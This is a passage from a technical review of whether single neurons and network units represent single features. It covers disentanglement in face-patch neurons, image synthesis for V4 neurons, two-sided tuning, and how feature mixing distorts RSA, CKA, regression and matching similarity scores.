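Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, had already described each face as a point in a space and found that a face cell's firing rate is proportional to the face's position along a single axis. The usual space comes from the active appearance model, which researchers build by hand from the positions of facial landmarks and the brightness of the image. Each cell's axis combined about six of the model's dimensions on average, so the cells have mixed selectivity if those dimensions are taken as the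 features.

Higgins, Chang and colleagues used the AM recordings to test whether a network could learn features that match single neurons better (*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, 2021). They chose a *beta-variational autoencoder* (β-VAE), which compresses an image into a small number of latent variables and rebuilds the image from them. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it has far fewer latent variables than inputs.

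For each image *x*, the encoder of a β-VAE produces a probability distribution *q*(*z*|*x*) over the latent variables *z*. The decoder uses values drawn from this distribution to rebuild the image. Averaged over all images, training maximises

E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − β · KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. In the second, *p*(*z*) is a fixed distribution in which the latent variables are independent and each follows a bell curve, and KL measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from it. The latent variables can carry information about the image only if there is some departure, and β sets how heavily it is penalised. At β = 1 the network is an ordinary variational autoencoder. At higher values, some latent variables stop carrying information, and each of the others often comes to control one recognisable property, so changing one might change only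 the smile in the rebuilt face.

Researchers call this separation *disentanglement*. The training objective encourages it but does not guarantee it, and the result can depend on the network's random starting point. Higgins and colleagues therefore trained 400 models, with 40 values of β and ten starting points for each. They judged disentanglement without neural data, by checking whether models trained from different starting points learned the same latent variables, ignoring differences in order and sign.

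They then measured how well each model's latent variables matched the neurons. For every neuron, they fitted a sparse regression that predicts its response from the *D* latent variables. If *p*ᵈ is the share of the total regression weight that falls on latent variable *d*, the neuron's *alignment* is

1 − *H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵈ log_D *p*ᵈ.

With ten latent variables, alignment is 1 if one has all the weight, about 0.70 if two share it equally, and 0 if all ten share it equally. The model's score is an average over neurons, with larger total weights counting for more.

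More disentangled models had higher alignment scores, with a correlation of 0.96 across the 400 models. The relationship also held among models with the same β. The most disentangled models scored higher than ordinary autoencoders, classification networks and the active appearance model. They also scored higher than random latent variables that were equally sparse, so sparse weights alone do not explain the result.

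Higgins and colleagues also reconstructed 62 faces that the model had not seen in training. They paired each of twelve latent variables with the neuron that matched it best, predicted the latent variables from these twelve neurons, and passed the predictions to the model's decoder. The ordinary variational autoencoder needed 27 neurons to produce reconstructions that people judged similar in quality.

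These results support the idea that single neurons can represent single properties of faces, but the match is far from complete. When 300 people chose labels for 11 of the latent variables from a list of 17 options, an average of 32% chose the most popular label, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Only about a tenth of neurons had a latent variable that explained more than half as much of their variation as all 50 dimensions of the active appearance model. The other neurons can still have high alignment scores because the score measures how exclusively a neuron depends on one of the available latent variables, and the β-VAE had found only some of the dimensions on which faces differ.

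### Whether clusters contradict the single-neuron result

Klindt and colleagues found that the directions K-means found in the same 159 neurons were easier to interpret than the neurons themselves. They could use only brightness and LPIPS to measure similarity because the photographs were greyscale and had no category labels.

The choice of photographs could have made the clusters look more coherent. The faces came from seven databases, which may differ in lighting, camera and the people they include. One of the largest contains Chinese faces. If the population responds to some of these differences, K-means may partly sort the faces by database, and both measures could rate the resulting groups as coherent. One could check this by repeating the comparison within a single database.

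Klindt and colleagues also compared the neurons and K-means directions with the latent variables of the 400 β-VAEs. They used two kinds of disentanglement measure:

- *DCI disentanglement* is the alignment score under another name. (DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which are three scores from the same framework.) It measures whether a neuron or direction depends on a single latent variable.
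- *MCC*, the mean correlation coefficient, measures the strength of the match. In its usual form, one pairs each neuron or direction with a different latent variable, choosing the pairs so that the absolute correlations are as high as possible overall, and averages those correlations.

The K-means directions tended to score higher than the neurons. Klindt and colleagues conclude that neurons may sometimes align with disentangled properties of faces, but that clusters involving several neurons align even better.

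Noise lowers correlations, so averaging several neurons should raise MCC even if they all represent the same thing. Its effect on DCI is harder to predict, because a sparse regression drops weak weights more readily when the data are noisy, which could make a single neuron look more exclusive than it is. The DCI result is therefore more interesting than the MCC result, but it also needs a comparison in which neurons and clusters are equally reliable. Higgins and colleagues could not correct for noise because they did not have each neuron's responses to separate presentations.

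The same problem affects another result, that the neurons and directions that correlated most strongly with any latent variable were also the easiest to interpret. Klindt and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretability and disentanglement are related. But differences in reliability could produce the relationship by themselves, because an unreliable neuron will correlate poorly with every latent variable and will also have a fairly haphazard set of top images. Testing 400 models does not help much, because every model is compared with the same neurons from the same two animals.

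Higgins and colleagues had also tested combinations of neurons. They mixed the responses of the 159 neurons at random, and alignment fell sharply. This is compatible with Klindt and colleagues' result, because neurons can match the latent variables better than most combinations do while a few well-chosen combinations match them better still. The random weights were all positive and every mixture included every neuron, so the mixtures closely resembled each other. Two of them would have a correlation of about 0.64 even if the original neurons were uncorrelated. The control therefore shows that single neurons align better than broad random averages, but it doesn't test K-means directions, which are not random averages.

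The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about what they imply. Another observation by Higgins and colleagues may resolve part of it. When they compared random subsets of neurons with the full population, the subsets did not reach perfect alignment, which they attribute to several neurons having similar tuning. If five noisy neurons all respond to smiles, each aligns with the smile variable, and their average aligns more closely. Single neurons would then represent single features, as Higgins and colleagues claim, but clusters would still score higher.

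One could distinguish redundancy from a mixed code by checking which neurons contribute to a good direction. In a mixed code, one neuron might respond to smiles plus age and another to smiles minus age. Their sum isolates smiles because the effects of age cancel. If the best directions depend on such cancellation, the features are spread over neurons with mixed selectivity. But if those directions mostly combine neurons with the same tuning, their advantage over single neurons comes from redundancy.

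Even cancellation would not require superposition. The β-VAEs had at most 50 latent variables, and the labelling test covered only 11, so the comparison always involved fewer features than the 159 neurons. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that the β-VAE misses many properties of faces, and a better model might find more. But a match to this few features cannot show that there are more features than neurons in total.

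Soulos and Isik (2024) later extended the idea to people in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*. Human raters could interpret most of the model's latent variables, and together the variables predicted fMRI responses to faces well. This suggests that disentangled features also help describe the human brain, but predicting voxel responses well does not show that one neuron represents one feature.

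### Voxels in the Natural Scenes Dataset

Klindt and colleagues also used fMRI data for their third reanalysis, this time from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which Allen and colleagues published in 2022. It contains responses from eight people who each saw between 9,000 and 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. Allen and colleagues collected it as a resource for linking neuroscience with artificial intelligence, so Klindt and colleagues had no earlier claim about single neurons to test.

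In the first of the eight people, K-means directions were easier to interpret than single voxels in all the brain areas that Klindt and colleagues tested. The gain tended to be largest when the program compared images by colour in early areas, such as part of the primary visual cortex, and by category in later areas that respond to faces and bodies. This pattern is reassuring because it roughly matches what these areas are thought to represent, but it would also appear if clustering simply gave a less noisy reading of each area.

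These results provide little evidence about how single neurons encode features, because each voxel pools signals from many cells, as Klindt and colleagues point out. Combining voxels could separate features that are mixed in the voxels but already separate in the individual cells.

### Transfer between people and sessions

Klindt and colleagues used the same dataset to ask whether interpretable directions are more stable than single units. If different brains represent the same features but spread them differently across units, a direction should have a closer counterpart in another person than a voxel does. The responses of single units may also change over weeks, a process called *representational drift*, while the features they jointly represent stay the same.

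The comparison between people used 1,000 images. Each voxel was matched to the voxel in another person's brain whose responses to these images correlated most strongly with its own. The comparison between sessions used 88 images that appeared in both the 13th and 14th sessions. In both comparisons, the K-means directions matched better than the voxels.

The comparison favoured the clusters. To transfer a cluster, Klindt and colleagues took the images it contained in the first brain and averaged the second brain's responses to them to get a new centre, which fits a new direction to the second brain. Each voxel could be matched with the best available partner, but not with a new combination of voxels. Some of the difference between clusters and voxels may therefore come from refitting the clusters.

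The refitting can also produce a match from noise. Suppose the second brain's responses are unrelated to the images, and any two response patterns are nearly perpendicular, as random patterns over many voxels tend to be. If a cluster from the first brain contains four images, refitting averages the second brain's responses to those four. Each response makes up a quarter of the average, so its cosine similarity to the new centre is about 0.5, while the similarity for all other images is about 0. The cluster will appear to match the same four images in both brains, although the second brain's responses contain no information about them.

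The effect shrinks as clusters grow, to about 0.2 for a cluster of 25 images. It could be considerable in the comparison between sessions, because dividing 88 images into 20 clusters would leave only about four images in each. It would disappear if the new centres came from one set of images and the test used another, but Klindt and colleagues do not report such a split.

A fairer test would fit the transferred directions on half of the shared images and measure the match on the other half. It would treat voxels the same way, using the first half of the images to find the combination of voxels in the second brain that best predicts each voxel in the first brain. If clusters still transferred better than voxels to the unseen images after the two were matched for reliability, that would be evidence that the brains share certain directions more closely than they share the tuning of voxels.

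*Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex and deep neural networks* describes another way to put several brains into a common space, a shared response model that derives one set of features for all participants. Such a model could refit voxels and any other direction in the same way, although it would also need to be tested on unseen images.

Klindt and colleagues relate their result on sessions to work by Roth and Merriam, who found in 2023 that the relative positions of activity patterns for different images stayed stable between sessions. This stability would be expected if the features persist while individual voxels drift. But even without drift, clusters would look more stable than voxels, because noise in each voxel's responses lowers its correlation between sessions. Comparing the correlation between sessions with the correlation between repeated presentations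 in one session would distinguish drift from noise, since only drift should make the correlation between sessions lower.

One could also test how much the result depends on the number of cells pooled in each measurement. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* used recordings from five macaques that viewed 700 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The recordings came from 11 reliable multi-unit sites in primary visual cortex and 170 units in face patches, each of which pools far fewer cells than a voxel does. If clusters transfer better than voxels mainly because voxels pool so many cells, the clusters' advantage should be smaller between pairs of these animals.

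## What single neurons respond to when images are designed for them

Klindt and colleagues judged each unit by the few pictures that drove it most strongly, out of at most about ten thousand shown to the animal or person. If none of the pictures shown contained what the unit responds to best, its top images might look unrelated only because each was a partial match. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a deep network to find or create images for one neuron at a time, which makes it easier to tell whether the neuron has one preference or several.

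### Two ways to find a neuron's best image

One approach starts with a model of the neuron. Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*. V4 is a stage of the visual pathway between the primary visual cortex (V1) and IT cortex. The researchers recorded more than 1,200 well-isolated V4 neurons in two macaques while showing the animals at least 9,000 greyscale photographs per session, each for 120 milliseconds.

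They passed the same photographs through a ResNet50 trained to classify images and recorded the activity of one of its middle layers. They modelled each neuron's response by fitting a position in the image and a set of weights on the layer's units at that position, followed by a simple non-linear function. On test photographs, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the neurons' mean responses.

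Willeke and colleagues then used the model to design an image. Starting from random noise, they calculated how each pixel should change to raise the predicted response, changed the pixels slightly, and repeated this 100 times while limiting the contrast. The result is the model's estimate of the neuron's maximally exciting image (MEI).

To test the prediction, the researchers showed MEIs to 55 of the neurons in one monkey on the same day they recorded those neurons. They also used the model to pick the seven most exciting crops from 5,000 photographs, and matched these to the MEI in size, position and contrast. On average, the MEIs drove the neurons more strongly than the crops did, and much more strongly than other neurons' MEIs did. The test covered only neurons whose responses the model predicted especially well, so the MEIs of the rest are less certain.

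The other approach needs no model of the neuron. A generative network turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The experimenter shows a batch of generated images, measures the neuron's firing rate for each, and passes the rates to a search algorithm, which generates new codes based on those that produced the highest rates. Over tens of rounds, the images "evolve" towards whatever drives the neuron, but only within the range of images the generator can produce.

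### Describable preferences in V4

If a neuron responds equally well to two unrelated features, repeated searches from different starting points should sometimes find one and sometimes the other. Willeke and colleagues ran 50 searches for each of 889 neurons whose responses their model predicted reasonably well. The images for any one neuron tended to show the same shapes and textures but differ in position, rotation or size. They also lay close together on a map that a network had learned by comparing images for similarity.

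This suggests that many V4 neurons have a single main preference, but the test could easily miss a second one. Willeke and colleagues kept only the images that activated the model strongly, which would exclude a feature that drives the neuron at, say, half its maximum rate. Training the map also pushed apart images for different neurons but never images for the same neuron, which may have made each neuron's images look slightly more consistent than they were.

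The preferences are often easy to describe. A clustering algorithm sorted the images into 17 groups, including eye-like patterns, grids, combs and fur. Willeke and colleagues judged by eye that several groups resemble what units in an early layer of InceptionV1 respond to. Some of the clarity may come from the ResNet50 they used, which had been trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, because such networks tend to produce more natural-looking synthetic images. A public review of *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* criticises the paper for not discussing this training.

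Neighbouring neurons tend to have similar preferences. Willeke and colleagues showed 25 people two sets of nine MEIs, one from neurons on the same probe and the other from neurons picked at random across sessions. The observers picked the same-probe set as more consistent in 73% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) proposes a coarser arrangement, in which interleaved clusters of V4 neurons encode either object shape or surface appearance.

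Earlier experiments in V4 synthesised images for multi-unit sites, which pool the activity of neighbouring neurons. The complexity of those images could have come from mixing several simple cells, but the MEIs of isolated neurons show that single cells can have complex preferences too. If neighbours respond to similar things, a multi-unit site may still have a coherent preference.

### Different images that share a local feature

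In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, Wang and Ponce (2026) give the example of a neuron that responds strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The neuron might represent three unrelated things, a possibility they connect with superposition. Or it might respond to one small feature in all three pictures that people overlook because they see whole objects.

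To find out, they evolved two sets of images at once for the same recording site, each with a different image generator. DeePSim mostly produces textures without coherent objects, while BigGAN produces photograph-like images of objects. They interleaved the two sets so that any drift in the recording would affect both, and scored each image by the site's firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. The main analyses cover 154 sessions in two macaques, with sites in V1, V4 and posterior IT cortex (PIT).

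At one PIT site, DeePSim's final image was a brown curved surface and BigGAN's was a bird-like animal on grass. The two images drove the site about equally, and the curve of the bird's neck resembled the curved surface. At another site, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place.

Wang and Ponce tested whether such overlap was systematic by finding which part of the images mattered for each site's response. They passed all the evolved images through AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer represents an image on a 13-by-13 grid. At each grid position, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the site's response from the layer's features there. The quality of the fit at each position gives an *attribution mask*, which is high where the image content predicts the response well.

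They then took the largest connected region of good fit, averaged its regression weights, and correlated these averages between the DeePSim and BigGAN evolutions. Comparing weights tests whether the same features mattered in both. Matching positions alone would be weaker evidence of this, because a site responds to the same part of the visual field whatever the image shows.

The median correlation was 0.13 for 84 pairs of evolutions from the same site and 0.004 for pairs from different sites. The difference is highly significant, but 0.13 is low, and the individual pairs ranged from −0.18 to 0.60. A second comparison used a network to measure the similarity of the final images. The average similarity was 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for those from different sites, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

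Wang and Ponce conclude that their results favour a shared local feature over superposition, though they allow that superposition may still occur at certain times during the response. Their results show that some apparently unrelated images have something in common. They are much weaker evidence against superposition, because Wang and Ponce found the same pattern of image similarity when they evolved images for units in artificial networks. Many such units have mixed selectivity, so showing this pattern doesn't rule out superposition. A neuron with two preferences could also show it if both generators happened to evolve images towards the same preference.

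The test was demanding in that most of the sites were multi-unit, and pooling cells with different preferences should have made a shared feature harder to find.

In PIT, texture images produced the stronger response between 50 and 90 milliseconds, and object images did so from 110 milliseconds onwards. Pairs of evolutions with more different time courses also had less similar images (a correlation of −0.29). Two images can therefore produce the same average firing rate with different time courses. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that the code in face patches changes during the response.

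### Neurons with two-sided tuning

Searching for the image that most excites a neuron does not show which images reduce its firing. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) studied both the highest and lowest responses of neurons in macaque V4. They measured the skewness of each neuron's responses to natural images, which is near 0 when responses spread evenly around their mean and high when a few images produce large responses and the rest produce very little. The median skewness was 0.87 for V4 neurons and 2.06 for units in a middle layer of ResNet50. Part of this difference arises because the ReLU sets a unit's negative values to zero.

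They then fitted models to the neurons and used them to pick, from 500,000 photographs, the ten predicted to excite each neuron most and the ten predicted to excite it least. They showed these to the animal in a later session. For the median neuron, the exciting images produced a larger response than 98.5% of randomly chosen photographs, and the suppressive images produced a smaller response than about 94%. Neurons also fired less during the suppressive images than during the blank screen that followed. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because some neurons briefly fire more after suppression ends.

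A second team, whose concurrent work Gondur and colleagues cite, found the same kind of tuning more widely. It recorded 453 neurons in macaque V1, 394 in macaque V4 and 1,074 across three mouse visual areas. For the macaque neurons, the team used fitted models to synthesise images that raised or lowered the predicted response and to screen 1.2 million photographs. For the mouse neurons, it screened 200,000 images.

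Many neurons had graded responses above and below a fairly high resting rate. In V4, the team classed 168 of the 205 well-predicted neurons this way. The ten least exciting images for these neurons resembled each other more than random images did, as did the ten most exciting. Suppression therefore seems to depend on particular features, such as a certain texture or arrangement of contours, and can't simply be due to a lack of exciting features.

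The second team did not show its synthesised suppressive images to the animals. Instead, it checked the models against recorded responses to photographs not used in training, and against separately trained models, including one with a different architecture for V4. These checks worked for neurons with graded responses but failed to identify suppressive images for neurons that are nearly silent at rest, which have little firing to suppress. Gondur and colleagues provided some of the missing direct evidence by testing model-chosen suppressive images on real neurons.

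The features that excite a neuron also seem to be unrelated to those that suppress it. In a simple model of V1, a neuron that responds most to vertical edges is suppressed most by horizontal ones, so the exciting feature predicts the suppressive one. Gondur and colleagues tested whether V4 neurons with similar exciting images also have similar suppressive ones. They described the images by 34 properties, such as colour, contrast and curve size, and found each neuron's nearest neighbours twice, once by exciting images and once by suppressive images. The two sets of neighbours overlapped little more than they did after the pairings were shuffled. The analysis used only 219 modelled neurons and a fixed list of properties, so it could have missed a subtler relationship.

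### Two features on opposite sides of the baseline

Two unrelated features can both excite a neuron, or one can excite it while the other suppresses it. Both cases are mixed selectivity, but of different kinds. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 35 times for a curved edge and 5 times for a pattern of dots. A downstream cell could distinguish the edge from the dots by this neuron's rate alone. If both features raised the rate to 35, the downstream cell would need input from other neurons to distinguish them.

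When both features appear together, the two-sided neuron's rate returns to 20 if their effects add up, the same as when neither is present. The pairs of opposites in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues have the same weakness.

Such a neuron is in superposition when considered alone, because it represents two features with one unit. The population may not be in superposition, because if a second neuron is excited by both features, the two neurons encode the features' sum and difference, as in the earlier case.

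Gondur and colleagues say that two-sided tuning "seemingly doubles" the capacity of V4 for feature selectivity. They trained a network to recognise objects from the responses of their model neurons, then discarded the part of each response below a threshold. With the lower part removed, they needed about 2.5 times as many neurons to match the original accuracy. This shows that the lower part of the range carries useful information, but a code without superposition could give the same result, because a neuron that represented a single property from dark to light would also lose information without its lower range.

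The doubling also depends on different neurons contributing different features. The second team found that the images that excite one neuron most or least often strongly excite or suppress other neurons, even in another animal. If many neurons share the same features, the population may represent far fewer than two features per neuron.

That team makes the more cautious claim that two-sided tuning may increase capacity by reducing the number of neurons needed. It argues that the gain is largest when both features occur often and independently, because the neuron then uses its whole range of firing rates. Superposition, by contrast, is most useful when features are rare and seldom interfere. Evidence that neurons use their range efficiently is therefore not necessarily evidence of superposition.

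### How common unrelated preferences are

None of these experiments measured what fraction of neurons are excited by several unrelated features. The searches in V4 suggest that such neurons are less common than lists of top photographs imply. But the second team's models predicted only about half of its V4 neurons well enough to analyse, and the excluded half may contain more neurons with complicated tuning. A more direct test would be to search for an image that drives a neuron strongly but looks as different as possible from its first MEI.

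Single neurons may commonly have unrelated preferences if suppression counts as well as excitation. The interpretability index would usually miss this, because a neuron excited by one feature and suppressed by an unrelated one could still have five very similar top images.

People also seem to understand a V4 neuron better when they see both the images that excite it most and those that excite it least. Gondur and colleagues asked volunteers which of two images would produce the larger response in a model neuron. Volunteers who first saw only the most exciting images did about as well as those who saw no examples, while those who saw both kinds did better. For ResNet50 units, the most exciting images alone were as useful as both kinds together. The experiment covered only ten model neurons and ten network units, and volunteers received feedback after every trial, so they could learn some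 of the tuning without examples.

A neuron's most and least exciting images together still leave much of its response unexplained. For V4 neurons with graded responses, the second team predicted the model's output for about 200,000 images from their similarity to these two images. The similarities explained 23% of the variation on average, compared with 4% for similarities to two random images.

The shape of a neuron's tuning curve also depends on how close the tested images are to the neuron's peak response. After evolving BigGAN images, Wang and Ponce varied them step by step along different directions in the generator's latent space. When the evolution had raised firing strongly, 52% of the tuning curves that showed a clear effect rose to a peak and fell again, and 12% rose or fell steadily. When it had not, 25% rose and fell again, and 36% rose or fell steadily. The formula for superposition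 assumes responses change in proportion to the strength of each feature. An experiment that stays far from a neuron's peak could support this assumption even if the assumption fails closer to the peak.

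## How different mixing of the same features changes similarity scores

Two systems can represent exactly the same features and still have few units that respond alike, because each may mix the features differently. Researchers usually compare systems with an *alignment score*, which measures how similar their responses to the same images are. (This is unrelated to the alignment of single neurons that Higgins and colleagues measured.) Most of these scores use the unit responses directly, so a low score could mean that the features differ or only that they are mixed differently.

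### The measures

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) starts by comparing images within each system. For images *i* and *j*, it multiplies the two activity patterns unit by unit and adds the products:

*M*ᵢⱼ = *y*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ.

This fills a table with one row and one column per image. The RSA score is the correlation between the two systems' tables over all pairs of different images, so nobody has to match units in one system to units in the other. RSA is a family of methods because one can choose one measure for comparing images and another for comparing the tables, as the benchmark *ReSi* (2024) describes. The measures used here are those of Liu and colleagues.

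*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses nearly the same tables. It first subtracts each unit's mean response, then takes the cosine similarity of the tables:

CKA = ⟨*M*₁, *M*₂⟩ / (‖*M*₁‖ ‖*M*₂‖).

Here ⟨*M*₁, *M*₂⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖*M*‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. RSA and CKA often agree. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) applied both to human fMRI data, and the results correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. They differed partly because CKA is more sensitive to the few components that dominate the activity.

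*Linear regression* predicts each unit's response in the second system from a weighted sum of the units' responses in the first. The score is either *R*², the share of variation that the prediction explains, or the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Swapping the two systems can change the score.

*Matching* is stricter because it compares individual units. One-to-one matching pairs the units of the two systems for the highest average correlation, much as MCC does with neurons and latent variables. This requires equal numbers of units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed that requirement by letting a unit divide its weight among several partners. Their *soft matching* score is the largest possible value of

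Σ *P*ᵢⱼ · corr(unit *i*, unit *j*),

where the entries of *P* are not negative, each row adds up to 1/*m*₁ and each column adds up to 1/*m*₂. With equal numbers of units, the score is the same as for one-to-one matching.

Semi-matching, a simpler alternative, pairs every unit with its best partner even if other units already have that partner, which favours large systems. Suppose two networks have three units each, with no correlation between them, and a third network contains copies of all six. Semi-matching gives the first two networks a score of 0 with each other, but gives each a perfect 1 with the third. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5 with the third, because half of the third network's units have no counterpart.

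Rotating a system's activation space doesn't change RSA or CKA scores, and applying any reversible linear transformation to it doesn't change regression scores. Rotation does change matching scores. In the earlier example with two units and three features, turning the triangle of feature directions by 45 degrees would produce a second system. Comparing the two systems with RSA, CKA or regression would give a perfect score, but soft matching would give about 0.71 if the features were uncorrelated and varied equally.

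### Matching units that mix different features

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how mixing features affects the matching score. They assume that the features are *white*, meaning they have a mean of zero, vary equally and are uncorrelated. If each unit's weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the correlation between two units is the sum, over all features, of one unit's weight multiplied by the other's. The table of all these correlations is *A*₁*A*₂ᵀ, where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the tables of weights for the two sets of units and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The matching score depends only on this table of correlations.

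Suppose a unit in one system responds only to faces, and the closest unit in the other responds equally to faces, wheels and lettering. The mixed unit's weights are each 1/√3, so the two units correlate at 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the mixed unit combined *q* features equally, the correlation would be 1/√*q*.

Similarity scores can be even lower when both systems have mixed units. If each unit in one system combines two features (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), while the other system's units combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best-matched units share only one of their two features and correlate at 0.5. Both systems represent the same features, but the score makes them look only moderately similar.

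A low matching score is not evidence of superposition, though. The two units described earlier, which carry the sum and the difference of two features, are not in superposition, yet their matching score with two pure units is only 0.71.

Longon and colleagues also prove that the matching score reaches 1 if one first recovers the features from each system. The proof assumes that the conditions of compressed sensing hold and that the recovery method is exact. Sparse autoencoders recover features only approximately, so experiments that use them can only approach this result.

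### RSA, CKA and regression under random mixing

Rotation has no effect on RSA and CKA, so the two systems must differ in some other way for these scores to fall. With white features and many images, Liu and colleagues show that both scores approach

⟨*G*₁, *G*₂⟩ / (‖*G*₁‖ ‖*G*₂‖), where *G* = *A*ᵀ*A*.

The Gram matrix *G* has one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the features' directions, and its other entries measure how much each pair of directions overlaps. If all directions are perpendicular and equally long, *G* is the same for every system apart from scale, and the score is 1. The triangle's directions overlap, but by the same amount in every orientation, so the score is also 1. The score falls when the two systems differ in which features overlap or how strongly they overlap.

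Random mixing produces such a difference. Suppose each system gives each of *n* features a random direction of length 1 in a space with *m* units:

1. Each Gram matrix has *n* diagonal entries, all equal to 1. They contribute *n* to the numerator.
2. The other *n*(*n* − 1) entries are random overlaps that average zero. Because the two systems are independent, the products of their overlaps also average zero and add nothing to the numerator on average.
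3. In the denominator, the overlaps are squared and cannot cancel. A squared overlap averages 1/*m*, so ‖*G*‖² is about *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/*m*.
4. The score is therefore about *n* / (*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/*m*), which simplifies to *m*/(*m* + *n* − 1).

Liu and colleagues draw each weight at random instead of fixing the length of the directions. For weights from a Gaussian distribution, they calculate a score of *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). Either way, the score is close to *m*/*n* when there are far fewer units than features.

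With 1,000 features and 100 units in each system, the expected similarity score is 100/1,101, or about 0.09. A researcher would probably conclude that the systems have almost nothing in common, although they represent exactly the same features. If ten features are present in each image, recovering them from either system is plausible, though not guaranteed. The quantity from compressed sensing, *k* ln(*n*/*k*), is then about 46, and each system has more than twice that many units.

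For regression, the best weights are *W* = *A*₂*A*₁ᵀ(*A*₁*A*₁ᵀ)⁻¹, and the score is

*R*² = 1 − ‖*A*₂ − *WA*₁‖² / ‖*A*₂‖².

The mean squared error is ‖*A*₂ − *WA*₁‖² divided by the number of units in the second system. Regression can predict only the part of a unit's response that depends on feature combinations available in the first system. With random mixing, this part averages *m*₁/*n* of the total, or 0.10 in the example.

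The table compares the measures for several pairs of systems with the same white features. The values for random mixing are expected scores.

| Pair of systems | RSA and CKA | Regression (*R*²) | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 features, 2 units each, one system rotated by 45° | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 features, 100 random units each | 0.09 | 0.10 | below 0.1 |
| 1,000 features, 1,000 random units each | 0.50 | 1 | about 0.1 |
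| 2 features, 2 pure units against 11 (10 copies of one, 1 of the other) | 0.77 | 1 | 0.59 |

In the third pair, neither system has more features than units, so there is no superposition. RSA and CKA still give only 0.50, because random directions overlap even when there is room for perpendicular ones. Regression gives a perfect score because 1,000 units are enough to reconstruct all 1,000 features.

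The last pair has no mixing, but copying a unit makes its feature count for more in the similarity between images. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that rescaling or duplicating units changes how much each contributes to linear CKA, so two networks that are equivalent by its definition may not score highly. A low CKA score can therefore come from random mixing without superposition, from unequal numbers of copies or from different features.

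Liu and colleagues checked their formulas by simulating pairs of systems with 1,000 shared features and independent Gaussian mixing. They used 16,384 simulated images, each containing 2 to 64 of the features, and averaged over 200 pairs for each number of units. RSA, CKA and regression scores all fell steadily as the number of units decreased. The simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show whether real systems mix features in this way.

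### How a pair that shares less can score higher

CKA can also rank pairs of systems incorrectly, which makes its low scores a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of systems with 1,000 features each, of which 70% to 100% were shared. They fixed the number of units in one system and varied it in the other. Some pairs with fewer shared features had higher CKA scores than pairs with more.

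The calculation for random Gaussian mixing shows how this can happen. If both systems have *l* features and share a fraction *u* of them, the expected score is approximately

*u* · √(*m*₁/(*m*₁ + *l* + 1)) · √(*m*₂/(*m*₂ + *l* + 1)).

Suppose system A has 1,000 features in 450 units. System B has the same 1,000 features in only 150 units, and its score with A is about 0.20. System C shares only 700 features with A, but it has 450 units, and its score with A is about 0.22. C comes out ahead because the advantage of having more units outweighs the missing features. (These sizes are within the range that Liu and colleagues simulated, with 50 features present per image.)

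In this model, the ranking reverses only because B and C differ in size. If all the systems had the same number of units, a pair with more shared features would have a higher expected score. But researchers often compare systems of different sizes, such as small and large networks.

Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason larger networks tend to have higher alignment scores is that having more units raises the score even when the features stay the same. With 1,000 features, going from 100 to 200 units in each system raises the expected score from 0.09 to 0.17. This would happen only if the larger networks did not also add features in proportion to their size. Larger networks could also be converging on the same features, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the rise in scores alone.

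### Tests in small networks with known features

The theory predicts that alignment will rise if one recovers the features and compares those instead of the units. Longon and colleagues tested this in small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 64 made-up features and 8, 16 or 32 units. Each feature had a 10% chance of being present, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others. For each size, they trained two networks that differed only in their random initialization.

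Because the features are known, Longon and colleagues could read the mixing directly from the networks' weights. For each unit in one network, they looked for the most similar unit in the other, comparing only the weights for features that both networks represented well. For almost all units, the best correlation was below 0.5. So training from different starting points produces different mixing, at least in networks this small.

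They then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each network, with 64 latent variables to match the number of features. For networks with 16 and 32 units, soft-matching scores were much higher between the autoencoders' latent variables than between the original units. In the 32-unit networks, which represented nearly all the features, the score between latent variables was close to 1.

With 8 units, the score went down. Longon and colleagues suspect that it fell because the two networks had kept mostly different features. If so, the lower score may be more accurate, since two systems with different features should not look alike once those features are recovered.

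Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,024 simulated features, of which 32 or 64 were active at once. They first trained an autoencoder on the true feature values to find the best possible result. With this autoencoder, regression scores between the recovered features stayed near 1 wherever compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. Ordinary autoencoders, trained only on the units' activity, came fairly close to this result. When there were too few units for recovery, all the scores fell.

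In both tests, the experimenters set the number of latent variables to the true number of features. Liu and colleagues also gave the autoencoder the correct number of active features. Nobody knows either number for a real network or a brain.

### The random-autoencoder control

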